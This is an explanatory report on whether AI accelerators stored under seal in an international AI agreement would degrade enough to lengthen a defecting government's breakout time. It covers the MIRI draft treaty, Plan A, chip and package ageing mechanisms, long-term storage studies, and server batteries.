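# Ageing and obsolescence of AI accelerators in long-term storage, and their effect on breakout time

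## Sealed stockpiles of AI chips and the breakout problem

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, together with its attached memory. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Companies train and run large AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Governments could count and watch the chips far more easily than software or ideas, because the chips are expensive, only a few firms can make them, and a big cluster draws as much power as a town. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore start by controlling the chips.

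Any agreement that restricts AI training may leave its parties holding chips that they can no longer use, or can use only under inspection. They could destroy these surplus chips, or switch them off and keep them in a sealed stockpile, where seals, cameras or inspectors would reveal any removal or use. A government could later break the seals and switch the chips back on. One argument for storage is that time removes this risk, because electronics age and a ten-year-old chip performs poorly compared with new ones. If this is right, negotiators could allow storage, which owners would presumably accept more readily than destruction, and give up very little safety.

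### Parts of an accelerator, and why training takes thousands

The processor is a piece of silicon that does the multiplying and adding. Stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it in the same package, close enough to supply data at the rate it needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Solder joints attach the package to a circuit board, which also carries the components that convert the supply voltage to the low voltage the silicon runs on. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, storage drives, network cards, power supplies and fans. Racks of these servers need a cooling system and a fast network so thousands of accelerators can work on one model.

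Different factories make the parts of an AI accelerator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The agreement would put the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fabrication of processors, testing, packaging and server assembly under inspection. According to the paper, TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate HBM. After storage, an accelerator's performance is limited by whichever part has aged worst, and the accelerator cannot run without a working server.

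Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers. The work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion of these a second (989 TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in a coarser 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the same speed per chip, training it in a month would require about 1,600 H100s, and completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would require nearly 40,000.

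Memory requirements have the same effect. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills the HBM of 25 H100s, and training needs additional memory for its working data.

The largest sites far exceed these quantities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put the data centre at Abilene, Texas, at about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with an estimated four of its eight buildings operational and 0.6 gigawatts of power. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.) If all of that capacity could work on one job at the speed assumed above, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over half an hour. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips if past growth continued. Even a small share of such a fleet would make a substantial sealed stockpile.

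### Breakout and breakout time

Breakout is a party's decision to abandon an agreement and build the prohibited AI system before others can stop it. Breakout time runs from that decision to the prohibited result. Scher and colleagues use the term specifically where that result is artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Arms controllers first used the idea of breakout time for nuclear weapons. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have that long to notice and react. Likewise, an AI agreement can withstand a breakout attempt only if breakout takes longer than the other parties need to detect the attempt and then stop it. But the chips for a large training run already exist, whereas Iran had no bomb when it signed and would have had to enrich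 more uranium to build one. A government with a stockpile of chips can skip manufacturing, which is probably the slowest step.

Seals and cameras help detect violations but do not prevent them. A government that has decided to leave an agreement openly can cut the seals in full view of the cameras, so the seals provide only early warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own verification measures, which are meant to catch covert violations and cannot prevent overt ones. Against overt violations, they rely on diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then on other countries disrupting the project by whatever means they have.

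### Monitored use, sealed storage and destruction

Monitored use is one of three options for surplus chips. The chips stay in their racks, powered and connected, and do permitted work such as answering people's questions with an existing model. Inspectors then have to tell permitted work from prohibited work, which is hard, but limiting the speed of the links between chips helps. Training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, so a data centre with deliberately slow cables can serve a model but can hardly train a large one. Of the three options, monitored use keeps the most economic value, but it probably also allows the fastest breakout, because the machines are already running, cooled and maintained by trained staff.

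Sealed storage makes the inspector's job much simpler, because the inspector has to establish only that the chips are present and off. The owner keeps the chips but loses the services they could have provided. How quickly the owner could use them again depends on what was sealed. Accelerators switched off in their racks, with the network and cooling plant intact, might need little more than power and some repairs, while bare accelerators in crates need servers, cables and a building.

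Destruction requires a single inspection. It is also the only one of the three options that a later government cannot reverse without making new chips.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft contains provisions for all three. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervises those above 10²². To make these limits enforceable, Article V would require each party to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are within the limit, but three exceed it. Parties would file a register of their clusters, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

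Article VII covers chip use. If the coalition's technical body judges that it cannot verify how the hardware is being used, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off. This is the closest the draft comes to a sealed stockpile. Large data centres may stay where they are under private ownership, so the powered-off hardware could well be complete machines still installed there rather than crated in a warehouse.

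Article V also counts broken, defective, surplus or otherwise decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their components without the body's express permission. Otherwise, a party could report working chips as broken and keep them. The rule also means that the draft gives no discount for age. The H100-equivalent measures only operations per second, so a working H100 would still count as one in 2045.

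Under Article VI, the coalition may cap the yearly production of AI chips. The cap would leave room for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications" while preventing a build-up that would shorten breakout time. Scher and colleagues evidently expect working chips to need replacing, but they do not spell out that every replacement creates a surplus chip. Unless the owner has the old chip destroyed under supervision, it is still recorded as functional, so routine replacement could enlarge a stockpile year by year.

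### Why the draft does not simply destroy the chips

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan is too lax because it lets AI chips continue to exist. They concede that, with the chips in place, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence quickly and leave others little time to intervene. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure.

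That figure is a judgement, given without a calculation, and it depends on two conditions. The first is that chip factories are destroyed along with the chips, since a country with a working chip industry could replace its accelerators much sooner. The second is that training methods do not improve. The draft cites an estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods, cuts the FLOP needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. After ten years at that pace, a very small number of chips would be dangerous, so the draft would restrict research on such improvements.

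The authors still choose to keep the chips. They think that inspectors can track chips and verify their use, and that running existing AI models brings large benefits. They also want to encourage countries to join by letting them own chips under supervision. On balance, they do not find the longer breakout time "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same reasoning in its version of the text.

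These are mostly reasons for keeping chips in use. A sealed chip provides none of the benefits that Scher and colleagues want to preserve, so the case for storing it rests on the prospect of legitimately switching it on again. They describe shut-off partly as a temporary measure. Chips might have to stay off until monitoring technology matures, which they expect to take two to five more years of development, and then perhaps one or two years to retrofit existing chips. Storage for that long is a modest test of any electronic device. But they also want a halt that could last for decades, and chips that never qualify for release would stay sealed for as long as the halt does. An argument based on ageing is much stronger for those chips than for chips stored only until monitoring is ready.

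Keeping chips in a few known places does work against breakout in one way, because rivals can watch and reach them more easily. In the paper, consolidation makes it easier for parties to "disable" the chips of a persistent violator, while the version on If Anyone Builds It uses the word "destroy". A sealed stockpile adds less to a breakout than its size suggests if others can bomb it before its owner can empty it. The owner might therefore insist on storing it somewhere well protected.

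### Plan A and its inspected sites

A more permissive scheme, Plan A, appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, summarises how chips would be handled. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing ones through customer records and by locating large data centres, which are easy to see. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each side then moves its chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors may inspect them. Monitoring equipment at these sites, which would take a year or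 two to get ready, shows both governments what the chips are doing.

Plan A is mainly a scheme for monitoring chips in use. In its scenario, the chips in a whitesite keep running, and AI development continues under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The scenario is relevant to storage because inspectors miss 1.5 per cent of the chips. Plan A calculates that a covert project using only those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. It would need less time if the owner also seized a reserve of known but sealed chips. Even a reserve of another 1.5 per cent would double the project's hardware, provided that the chips still worked.

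Friedman, a critic of Plan A, reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors put the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. Anyone relying on ageing to make a stockpile harmless therefore has to consider what condition the chips would be in after five or ten years, not only after thirty. The AI Futures Project also lists a longer halt, Plan S, among its alternatives, and one of its members has written that it "might even be better than Plan A". Under such a halt, the seals would have to hold for longer, and more chips would probably be behind them.

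### The argument for storage in four premises

The claim that a sealed stockpile is almost as safe as a destroyed one can be laid out like this:

1. Stored chips decay.
2. Newer chips outclass them.
3. Stored chips therefore add little to a breakout.
4. Keeping them therefore costs little safety compared with destroying them.

Evidence from data centres can be misleading about how AI chips decay in storage, because chips in service suffer wear-out, the damage that current, voltage, heat and temperature cycles do during operation. A stored chip avoids nearly all of that damage but still undergoes shelf ageing, which proceeds without power through corrosion, moisture uptake and the slow loss of stored charge. There appears to be no published test of AI accelerators after years in storage, so estimates have to rely on evidence from other electronics.

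The claim about newer chips concerns obsolescence, in which a chip still works as before but loses value because better chips appear or support ends. Scher and colleagues make a similar claim in the MIRI draft, where they write that the life cycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years". They give this as the reason for being more lenient about trade in chips than about trade in chip-making equipment, since a chip bought today adds to a country's capacity for a few years, while a factory adds to it for many. This reasoning is sensible for trade, but it does not distinguish chips that fail from chips that their owners replace with better ones, and only failures would reassure an inspector guarding a warehouse.

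The draft also weakens the remark as an argument about storage. Article VIII restricts the design of higher-performing or more efficient AI chips and advances in the fabrication of chips for AI. If those restrictions worked, the best chip on the market ten years into the agreement might be little better than the best one at its start, and the sealed chips would not fall far behind. Obsolescence would be strongest if the agreement failed to hold back chip design.

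An outdated chip still does as many operations per second as it did when it was new. Whether it matters to a breakout depends on how many operations the prohibited system takes and on what other hardware the party can get. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors must find old chips as well as track new ones, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever share of the world's total they make up. Old chips may be slow and use electricity inefficiently, but the cost of power is unlikely to deter a government in the middle of a breakout.

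How much more delay destroying the chips would give than sealing them depends on whether chip factories are still running. If they are, and a defecting government can get hold of their output, destroying the old stock may not delay that government for much longer than sealing it would. If the factories have gone, a sealed stockpile may be the only large source of accelerators left, and keeping it could lose most of the decade that Scher and colleagues hope to gain. A government that thought its sealed chips worthless would have little reason to resist destroying them, so a refusal suggests that it values them as a hedge in case the agreement fails, ends or is broken by others.

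## What happens to a chip and its package without power

Wear-out nearly stops when an accelerator is powered off, but shelf ageing continues in the metals, plastics and adhesives around the silicon. Its rate depends on the temperature and humidity in storage.

### Damage that needs power

Electromigration occurs when electrons flowing through a chip's wiring push metal atoms along with them. Metal piles up at one end of a wire and leaves voids at the other, and eventually the wire breaks. *Electromigration, TDDB and NBTI/PBTI*, a textbook chapter on chip reliability, puts current densities in modern wiring at several million amperes per square centimetre. In Black's equation, the standard formula for electromigration, expected life is inversely proportional to a power of the current density, so the predicted life grows without limit as the current falls to zero.

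Voltage damages the transistors. Each one has a gate, an electrode that switches it on and off, above an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. Voltage across that layer slowly creates defects, and once enough of them line up, current leaks through the layer, a failure called dielectric breakdown. In a hot chip, the gate voltage also traps charge in and near the insulator, so the transistor needs more voltage to switch and works more slowly. This effect, called bias temperature instability, partly reverses once the voltage is removed, so a worn chip may work slightly better after storage than before.

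The usual models of chip wear reflect this dependence on power. *Comparison of Effects of Process Technology-Derived Input Parameters of Die-Level Failure Models* (Vora, 2025) compares models of electromigration, dielectric breakdown and hot carrier injection, in which fast-moving electrons damage the insulator. The models' electrical inputs are the gate voltage and the currents through the transistor and wiring, all of which are zero in a sealed, unpowered chip.

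Thermal cycling also does much less harm in storage, though it still occurs. Silicon, copper, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts, so heating and cooling strain the joints between them. A working accelerator may heat up by tens of degrees whenever a job starts, while a stored one warms and cools only with the building.

Temperature swings in an unheated building could still crack a chip. In *Long Term Dormant Storage Experiment of COTS Components Under Field Conditions*, López, Wavrik and colleagues (2007) describe a test by Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, which placed 8,000 unpowered commercial components of eight types at five sites from Alaska to Florida. They used accelerated tests and local temperature records to forecast when temperature swings would crack the first chip of each type. For seven types, the earliest forecast at any site was 87 years.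 For the eighth, a small radio-frequency part, the forecast was 242 years in Alaska but only six in Albuquerque. Storing chips in a building with a steady temperature would remove most of this risk.

Damage to a chip's wiring usually requires current, but stress migration can occur with the power off. *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (Blish and Durrant, 2000) includes it in a review of how chips fail. Metal atoms in the wiring move to relieve mechanical stress left over from manufacturing. The process is very slow at room temperature and probably matters little in a cool store.

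### Damage that continues on the shelf

The plastics around a chip absorb water from the air. *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014), published by the German electrical industry's trade association, ZVEI, puts the amount at up to 0.5 per cent of the plastic's weight. If a damp part then passes through a soldering oven, the water turns to steam and can split the package, which engineers call the popcorn effect, so manufacturers ship sensitive parts in sealed bags with a drying agent. An accelerator already on its board does not need to go through the oven again, so the popcorn effect is mainly a risk during repairs that involve resoldering.

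Moisture can also corrode metal inside the package. *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011* (Sorensen, 2004), another Sandia report, describes the most informative case. For a US Army storage programme, technicians soldered 1,200 simple logic chips to small cards and left them unpowered in missile containers, some at army and air force bases and some on a supply ship. No chip failed in the first 4.25 years. By the next test, after 4.5 years in the containers and 7.3 years in all, eight had failed. Seven of the eight were among the 300 chips that had been on the ship, a failure rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the rest.

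When Sorensen opened the failed chips, he found corrosion on the bare aluminium pads where wires met the silicon, but almost none on the aluminium lines under a protective layer. He concluded that corrosion needed both moisture and contamination, mainly chloride, and that the contamination had probably entered during manufacture. The moisture came later, from the humid air on the ship. He also points out that a working chip's own heat dries it out, so storage is harsher than use in this respect.

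Accelerators normally connect their silicon through solder bumps instead of wires on bare pads, so they largely avoid this weak point. Humidity probably still matters, though, because dry storage can protect even a chip with a manufacturing defect, while damp storage will expose the defect years later.

Solder joints change too. When molten solder meets copper, they react to form a thin layer of intermetallic compounds, which bond the joint but are more brittle than the solder. The layer keeps thickening after the solder has set. *Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions*, an article in the trade publication I-Connect007, says that the growth rate doubles with every 10°C of warming. By that rule, the layer grows 128 times as fast at 90°C, a plausible temperature for a busy accelerator, as it does at 20°C. The rule is rough over so wide a range, but even if the true ratio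 were half as large, one year at 90°C would age a joint as much as six decades at 20°C. For ordinary solder joints, intermetallic growth is therefore a weak reason to expect stored accelerators to fail.

Tin whiskers are harder to predict. These hair-thin crystals grow out of tin surfaces and can cause short circuits. ZVEI says they are typically 0.2 to 10 micrometres in diameter and up to several millimetres long, and that lead-free solders are particularly prone to them. A protective coating slows their growth but does not prevent it. Rochester Electronics' *The Effects of Long-Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components* cites NASA for the view that there is no single accepted explanation for whiskers and that they may appear after anything from seconds to years. Rochester, which sells discontinued chips, infers that there is no direct link between whiskers and a component's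 age. That does not follow, because if some whiskers take years to start growing, more of them can appear during longer storage.

Underfill is a hard adhesive that fills the gap beneath the silicon and spreads mechanical strain over the solder bumps. Thermal interface material is the paste, pad or soft metal that carries heat from the chip to its cooler. ZVEI does not discuss underfill by name, but it says in its guidelines that cured adhesives age much as plastics do, becoming brittle and gripping less firmly. It gives no rates. If underfill comes loose, the bumps bear more of the strain each time the chip warms up, and there is no practical way to replace the underfill. Dried-out thermal material makes the chip run hot and slow itself down. Technicians can usually renew the layer under a removable cooler, so a government in a hurry would need some labour to fix that fault but would lose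 few accelerators to it.

No single climate is best for all these materials. I-Connect007 recommends 12°C and less than 5 per cent relative humidity, as a compromise between limiting intermetallic growth and limiting whiskers, which it expects to be worse in the cold. ZVEI says that moderate temperatures favour whiskers, and suggests 15 to 40°C and 30 to 70 per cent humidity where the manufacturer gives no advice. It warns that very dry air makes plastics brittle, although this is partly reversible. It also describes tin pest, in which tin below 13.2°C can slowly turn into a grey, crumbling form, though some alloying metals suppress it. These disagreements are over small adjustments, and nobody recommends hot, damp storage.

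### High-bandwidth memory after power-off

HBM stores each bit as a charge on a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second unless the chip keeps refreshing it, so an accelerator loses everything in its HBM whenever the power goes off. The same loss happens at every ordinary restart, after which the operator reloads the model from storage drives, so nothing in the HBM has to survive long-term storage. Firmware kept in flash memory does have to survive, because the machine needs it to start.

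Any lasting damage to HBM would probably be mechanical. A stack typically consists of eight or more thinned memory dies, with copper columns running through the silicon and thousands of solder joints between adjacent dies. These joints are only tens of micrometres across, so intermetallic compounds take up a much larger share of each one than of an ordinary joint, and may use up the solder completely. A fully converted joint is fairly stable, but it is stiffer and may contain voids, so it can absorb less strain.

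Texas Instruments' *Flip-chip BGA reliability* (2018) offers some indirect evidence in the absence of storage tests on accelerators. It covers packages that, like accelerators, have their silicon mounted face down on solder bumps. The company routinely tests such packages by baking them for a long period to speed up the diffusion of metals and the formation of voids, and in its experience the test "very rarely results in failures". This is reassuring about the bumps under a processor, but less so about HBM, whose joints are smaller and whose dies are thinner and stacked.

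Experience with HBM in service is another reason for moderate optimism. HBM sits beside a hot processor and warms and cools for years, so its joints have to tolerate more diffusion and strain in use than they would in cool storage. It is still uncertain whether the adhesives will hold the stack together when it heats up again after 10 or 20 years on the shelf.

### Calculating the effect of heat and humidity

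Most shelf ageing involves atoms or molecules that have to get over an energy barrier before they can move or react. Heat helps them do so. The Arrhenius equation, which *Reliability Models for Failure Mechanisms* gives as the basic relation between temperature and degradation, expresses this as

R = A · exp(−Eₐ / kT)

where R is the rate of the process and A is a constant for that process. Eₐ is the activation energy, the height of the barrier in electronvolts (eV). T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. Processes with a high activation energy speed up sharply with warming, and those with a low one respond weakly.

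Corrosion also depends on humidity. In 1986 Peck, in *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, collected 61 published measurements of how long chips in epoxy packages lasted in damp heat, and fitted them with

t = C · RHⁿ · exp(Eₐ / kT)

where t is the time to failure, C is a constant and RH is the relative humidity in per cent. The best fit had n = −2.66 and Eₐ = 0.79 eV. The exponential has a plus sign this time because the formula gives a lifetime, which shrinks as the rate of corrosion grows.

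Take a cool, dry store at 15°C and 30 per cent humidity, and a hot, humid one at 35°C and 80 per cent. The constant C cancels when one lifetime is divided by the other, which leaves two factors:

- Temperature: exp[(0.79 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/288.15 − 1/308.15)] ≈ 7.9
- Humidity: (80/30)^2.66 ≈ 13.6

Multiplying the factors gives about 107, so a chip in the cool, dry store should take roughly a hundred times as long to fail from corrosion. Peck lists two other pairs of values that fit his data almost as well, and they give ratios of about 97 and 142. In this example, drying the air helps more than cooling it.

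Converting the ratio into years requires a measured lifetime. Peck puts the median life of epoxy-packaged chips of his time at around 5,000 hours in the standard test at 85°C and 85 per cent humidity. His formula converts that to about 43 years in the hot store and more than 4,000 years in the cool one. The larger figure means only that something other than this kind of corrosion would end the chip's life first.

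Neither figure is a forecast for an H100. Peck's data describe the corrosion of aluminium wiring, largely in tests with voltage applied, whereas accelerators use mostly copper wiring. Applied voltage speeds up corrosion, so his lifetimes are probably too short for an unpowered chip. The lowest humidity in his data was 50 per cent, and he thought the formula too pessimistic below about 30 per cent. He also warned against using it to predict the earliest failures, because a minority of the chips in a batch may be defective, as many as 10 per cent in some published data. Sorensen's ship-borne chips are consistent with that warning, since most still worked while a few contaminated ones corroded.

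López and colleagues applied Peck's formula to real storage sites. They treated n and Eₐ as uncertain, drew many random values for each, and combined these with the temperature and humidity recorded in the containers. The earliest corrosion failure they predicted at any site was after 37 years, at Huntsville, Alabama, where the containers had little or no climate control.

The owner of a stockpile can choose much better conditions. Air conditioning and dehumidifiers are ordinary warehouse equipment, and a government that kept its chips as a hedge would have good reason to install them. An agreement that relied on corrosion would therefore work only if it regulated temperature and humidity in storage, or if the owner neglected to control them.

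### Studies of chips after years in storage

The largest set of results comes from the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The industry had long scrapped parts after about two years on the shelf because it suspected that their metal contacts would no longer take solder. In *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, Madsen (2008) tested 20 types of device that had spent two to 17 years in warehouses kept below 40°C and 90 per cent humidity. He checked how well they took solder, examined the contacts of ten types under a microscope and opened packages to look at the silicon. He found no failure mechanism and put the shelf life at more than 15 years. The study concentrated on contacts plated with nickel, palladium and gold, and left out pure tin finishes and solder bumps.

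In *BGA Package Component Reliability After Long-Term Storage*, Key, Lange and Madsen (2009) filled part of that gap by testing 11 devices that connect through balls of solder, as accelerator packages do. The devices were two to ten years old and came from the same kind of warehouse. The researchers cut through solder balls from several devices to inspect the internal layers, and exposed some samples to steam for eight hours before soldering. The balls looked normal inside, and the parts soldered as well as new ones. They concluded that the shelf life was more than ten years. The cross-sections are more useful for an accelerator than the soldering results, because they show the condition of the joint material itself.

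*Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, published by Smith, Lange and colleagues in September 2021, reports a third study, from 2020. It covered 56 lots between 10 and 21 years old, from warehouses kept below 30°C and 80 per cent humidity. Nine of the lots dated back to Texas Instruments' 2008 work and had stayed in Singapore since. The team baked samples for four hours at about 155°C to age them further, then soldered between five and ten units from each lot. The units in the paper's table add up to 483, and none failed. Based on these results, Texas Instruments decided to drop its limits on storage time.

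Packing materials lasted longer in this study than Madsen expected. He had rated a standard moisture-barrier bag for 32 months and a special one for more than five years. Smith and colleagues found that humidity cards inside sealed bags still indicated dry conditions after more than a decade, and reported that the drying agent remained active for over 15 years. The difference is probably due in part to the more controlled warehouse. Whole servers do not fit in such bags, but an owner could dry the air in a whole room instead.

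Rochester Electronics has published three studies of its own stock. For the solderability study, a contract manufacturer mounted parts from 57 batches, three to 16 years old, on 20 circuit boards using a normal production line. X-ray and optical inspection found no defects. A second study, *Effects of Long-Term Storage on Mechanical and Electrical Integrity*, covered parts up to 17 years old. According to Rochester Electronics' *Long Term Storage Solutions*, this study used eight products from five suppliers, with three kinds of contact finish and varied storage histories. *Testing Confirms that Component Reliability Remains With Proper Long-Term Storage*, from the components distributor DigiKey, reports that the parts also passed functional and timing tests against their original specifications. This result matters more for a stockpile than soldering does, because it shows that old silicon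 still computes at its rated speed, although eight products are a small sample.

The third study, *Why Date Code Restrictions Are Obsolete*, is the most revealing because some of its results were bad. This presentation by Deisz, a Rochester vice president, covers parts between eight and 22 years old. In one of the industry's two standard solderability tests, 28 per cent of the lots showed a defect, and in the other, 29 per cent did. When four assembly sites mounted the same kinds of parts on real boards, inspectors found no defects. Deisz argues that the standard tests are too strict, and notes that the failures did not correlate with age. He may well be right, since board mounting is closer to actual use. But the youngest parts were eight years old, so his data cannot rule out damage in the first eight years.

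Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Rochester's business is selling parts that have been stored for years, and Texas Instruments can sell older stock if its customers stop worrying about date codes. Texas Instruments' *Product shelf life FAQs* refers customers to the company's own storage research. The measurements may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to results from laboratories that don't sell parts.

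Sandia's findings broadly agree with the sellers'. López and colleagues recorded 32 failures among their 8,000 parts over the first two rounds of annual tests, or 0.4 per cent, and most were not caused by ageing. The 20 failures in the first round included cases of poor soldering, manufacturing flaws and damage from static electricity. Of the 12 parts that failed in the second round, five passed on retesting, four passed after cleaning, and three had failures that the team could not reliably reproduce. Four radio-frequency parts in Arizona may have begun to corrode before the test equipment burned them out, but the team was not sure. It did not think that it had "definitively observed a wear out failure in dormant storage yet". Most of the parts had been in storage for only two or three years by then, so the result is little evidence of how parts fare in their second decade.

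### What the storage standards cover

Owners can base the design of a store on two standards. One is IEC 62435, a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on storing semiconductor devices for more than 12 months. Its second part, *Electronic components* (2017), covers how devices deteriorate and how to test for it. The topics include corrosion, moisture damage, the separation of layers inside a package, solder balls and bumps, and the loss of data from memory that should keep it without power. It also provides for periodic checks during storage. These would be awkward if the chips were sealed in storage, because inspectors would have to let the owner take chips out and run them.

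The American counterpart, GEIA-STD-0003A, is SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* (2017). It collects the best known practices for storing bare and packaged chips for more than a year. It excludes "built-in failure mechanisms", such as tin whiskers, the diffusion of metal platings and the growth of intermetallic compounds, on the grounds that they would occur whatever the storage conditions. An owner could therefore follow the standard in full and still lose accelerators to them. That reasoning is slightly overstated, since cooling slows intermetallic growth, although it cannot stop it.

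Both standards cover semiconductor devices, but an accelerator in a sealed data centre is part of a fully assembled machine. ZVEI addresses assembled boards but declines to give a general rule for them, and instead advises finding the component on each board that ages first.

### From small parts to accelerator packages

Most of these studies mainly test solderability, which hardly matters for a stockpile of finished accelerators. Their contacts are already soldered and will be soldered again only if a board needs repair. A failure rate of zero in a soldering test is weak evidence that a joint made ten years earlier will still carry current.

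Size makes the comparison even harder. The largest device that Smith and colleagues tested has 104 contacts, and Deisz's largest has 240. An H100's processor alone covers just over 800 square millimetres, and its package has thousands of solder balls underneath and far more microscopic joints inside. If an accelerator had 100,000 joints and needed every one of them, the chance of failure per joint would have to be about one in ten million for 99 per cent of accelerators to survive. Real packages can tolerate some failures, because many joints are duplicate power connections and HBM has some spare data lines. But a test of a few hundred small parts cannot measure a failure rate anywhere near that low.

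A large package also bends. Silicon expands by about three parts per million for each degree of warming, and the laminate beneath it by perhaps five times as much. Manufacturers join the two at high temperature, so the laminate shrinks more as the package cools, leaving the package slightly bowed. If nothing held the materials together, warming the laminate and a 28-millimetre square of silicon by 60°C would shift the silicon's corners by about 14 micrometres relative to the laminate. Solder and underfill have to absorb that movement. It is much smaller in small parts with the same mismatch, because it grows with distance from the centre.

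A stored package stays cold for years, which keeps it close to its most bowed shape. The solder slowly yields and relieves some of the stress, which is harmless in itself. When the owner switches the machine on again, the package flattens and strains the joints in the opposite direction. A working accelerator goes through the same movement at every restart, so a single warm-up should not break a sound joint. But the underfill may have become brittle or lost adhesion during storage, and joints that looked fine in the crate may then fail within days or weeks at full load. An inspection before restart might miss this. passive-components.eu's *How Long Term Storage Causes Aging in Electronic Components* warns that changes during storage may escape a visual check and still weaken a part mechanically.

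Some of the evidence comes from mounted parts. Sorensen's chips were soldered to cards throughout, and he traced their failures to the silicon's contact pads and mentioned no failed solder joints. *Reliability Assessment of Electronic Components Exposed to Long-Term Non-Operating Conditions* (McCluskey, Pecht and colleagues, 1998) brought together five studies of components and assemblies stored around the world for up to 28 years. Ordinary commercial chips in plastic packages survived regardless of the conditions, but some of the boards degraded. These studies cover a longer period than the sellers' studies, and their results suggest that boards may degrade before chips do. But the parts dated from the 1990s or earlier, when solder contained lead and packages were small and simple.

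The owner of an accelerator fleet could reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply by keeping a few hundred complete boards unpowered at 85°C for a year, then running them at full load through repeated starts and stops. That year would be equivalent to about 90 years at 20°C by the doubling rule for intermetallic growth, or around 50 by a more cautious Arrhenius calculation. A second batch stored in damp heat would test for corrosion. The trial would be less conclusive for underfill, because ageing in adhesives may not speed up with heat in the same way, but it would still test the right packages under the right kind of load.

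## Batteries, flash memory, cooling parts and firmware

An accelerator that survives storage intact still needs a server with power, cooling, a clock and a drive to start from. It also needs firmware, the low-level software stored in each device that runs before anything else can. Several of these supporting parts age faster in storage than silicon does. But most are cheap and easy to replace, and because they are not AI chips, an agreement on AI chips would probably let the owner keep new ones in an ordinary warehouse nearby.

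### Batteries and capacitors

A coin cell on the main board keeps a server's clock running while the power is off. The DGX H100, Nvidia's eight-accelerator server, uses a CR2032. Energizer's *Primary Lithium Coin Handbook and Application Manual* (2026) gives such cells a shelf life of 10 to 12 years at room temperature, with a loss of about 1 per cent of capacity a year. A cell inside a server also has to power the clock, which drains it faster. ZVEI calculates that a steady drain of one microampere uses 8.76 milliampere-hours (mAh) a year. A CR2032 holds roughly 235 mAh, so a clock that draws three microamperes would empty it in eight or nine years. The voltage stays nearly level until shortly before the cell runs out, so a reading taken halfway through gives little warning.

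A flat cell mostly causes minor problems. Nvidia's *Motherboard Tray Battery Replacement* lists symptoms including a wrong date, a setup screen at start-up and a prompt to press F1. To replace the cell, a technician slides out the motherboard tray, removes two network cards and the holder for the boot drives, fits a new cell and resets the clock. Nvidia does not supply the cell but says it is "easy to find at a convenience store". Nvidia's guide for the newer DGX B300 specifies the same cell. If the job takes an hour, 100 technicians working eight-hour days could replace the cells in 10,000 servers, with 80,000 accelerators, in 13 days.

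Lithium-ion backup units, which keep a rack running during short power cuts, have a shorter shelf life, which ZVEI puts at up to six years. It gives one to two years for the lead batteries common in older backup systems. The protection circuit inside a lithium-ion pack slowly drains it even when nothing is connected, and recharging a pack that has sat empty for years can be dangerous. After ten years the owner will probably have to replace all of them. A data centre can run without them, but a power cut would then stop a training run and lose the work done since the model was last saved. A government in a hurry might accept that risk.

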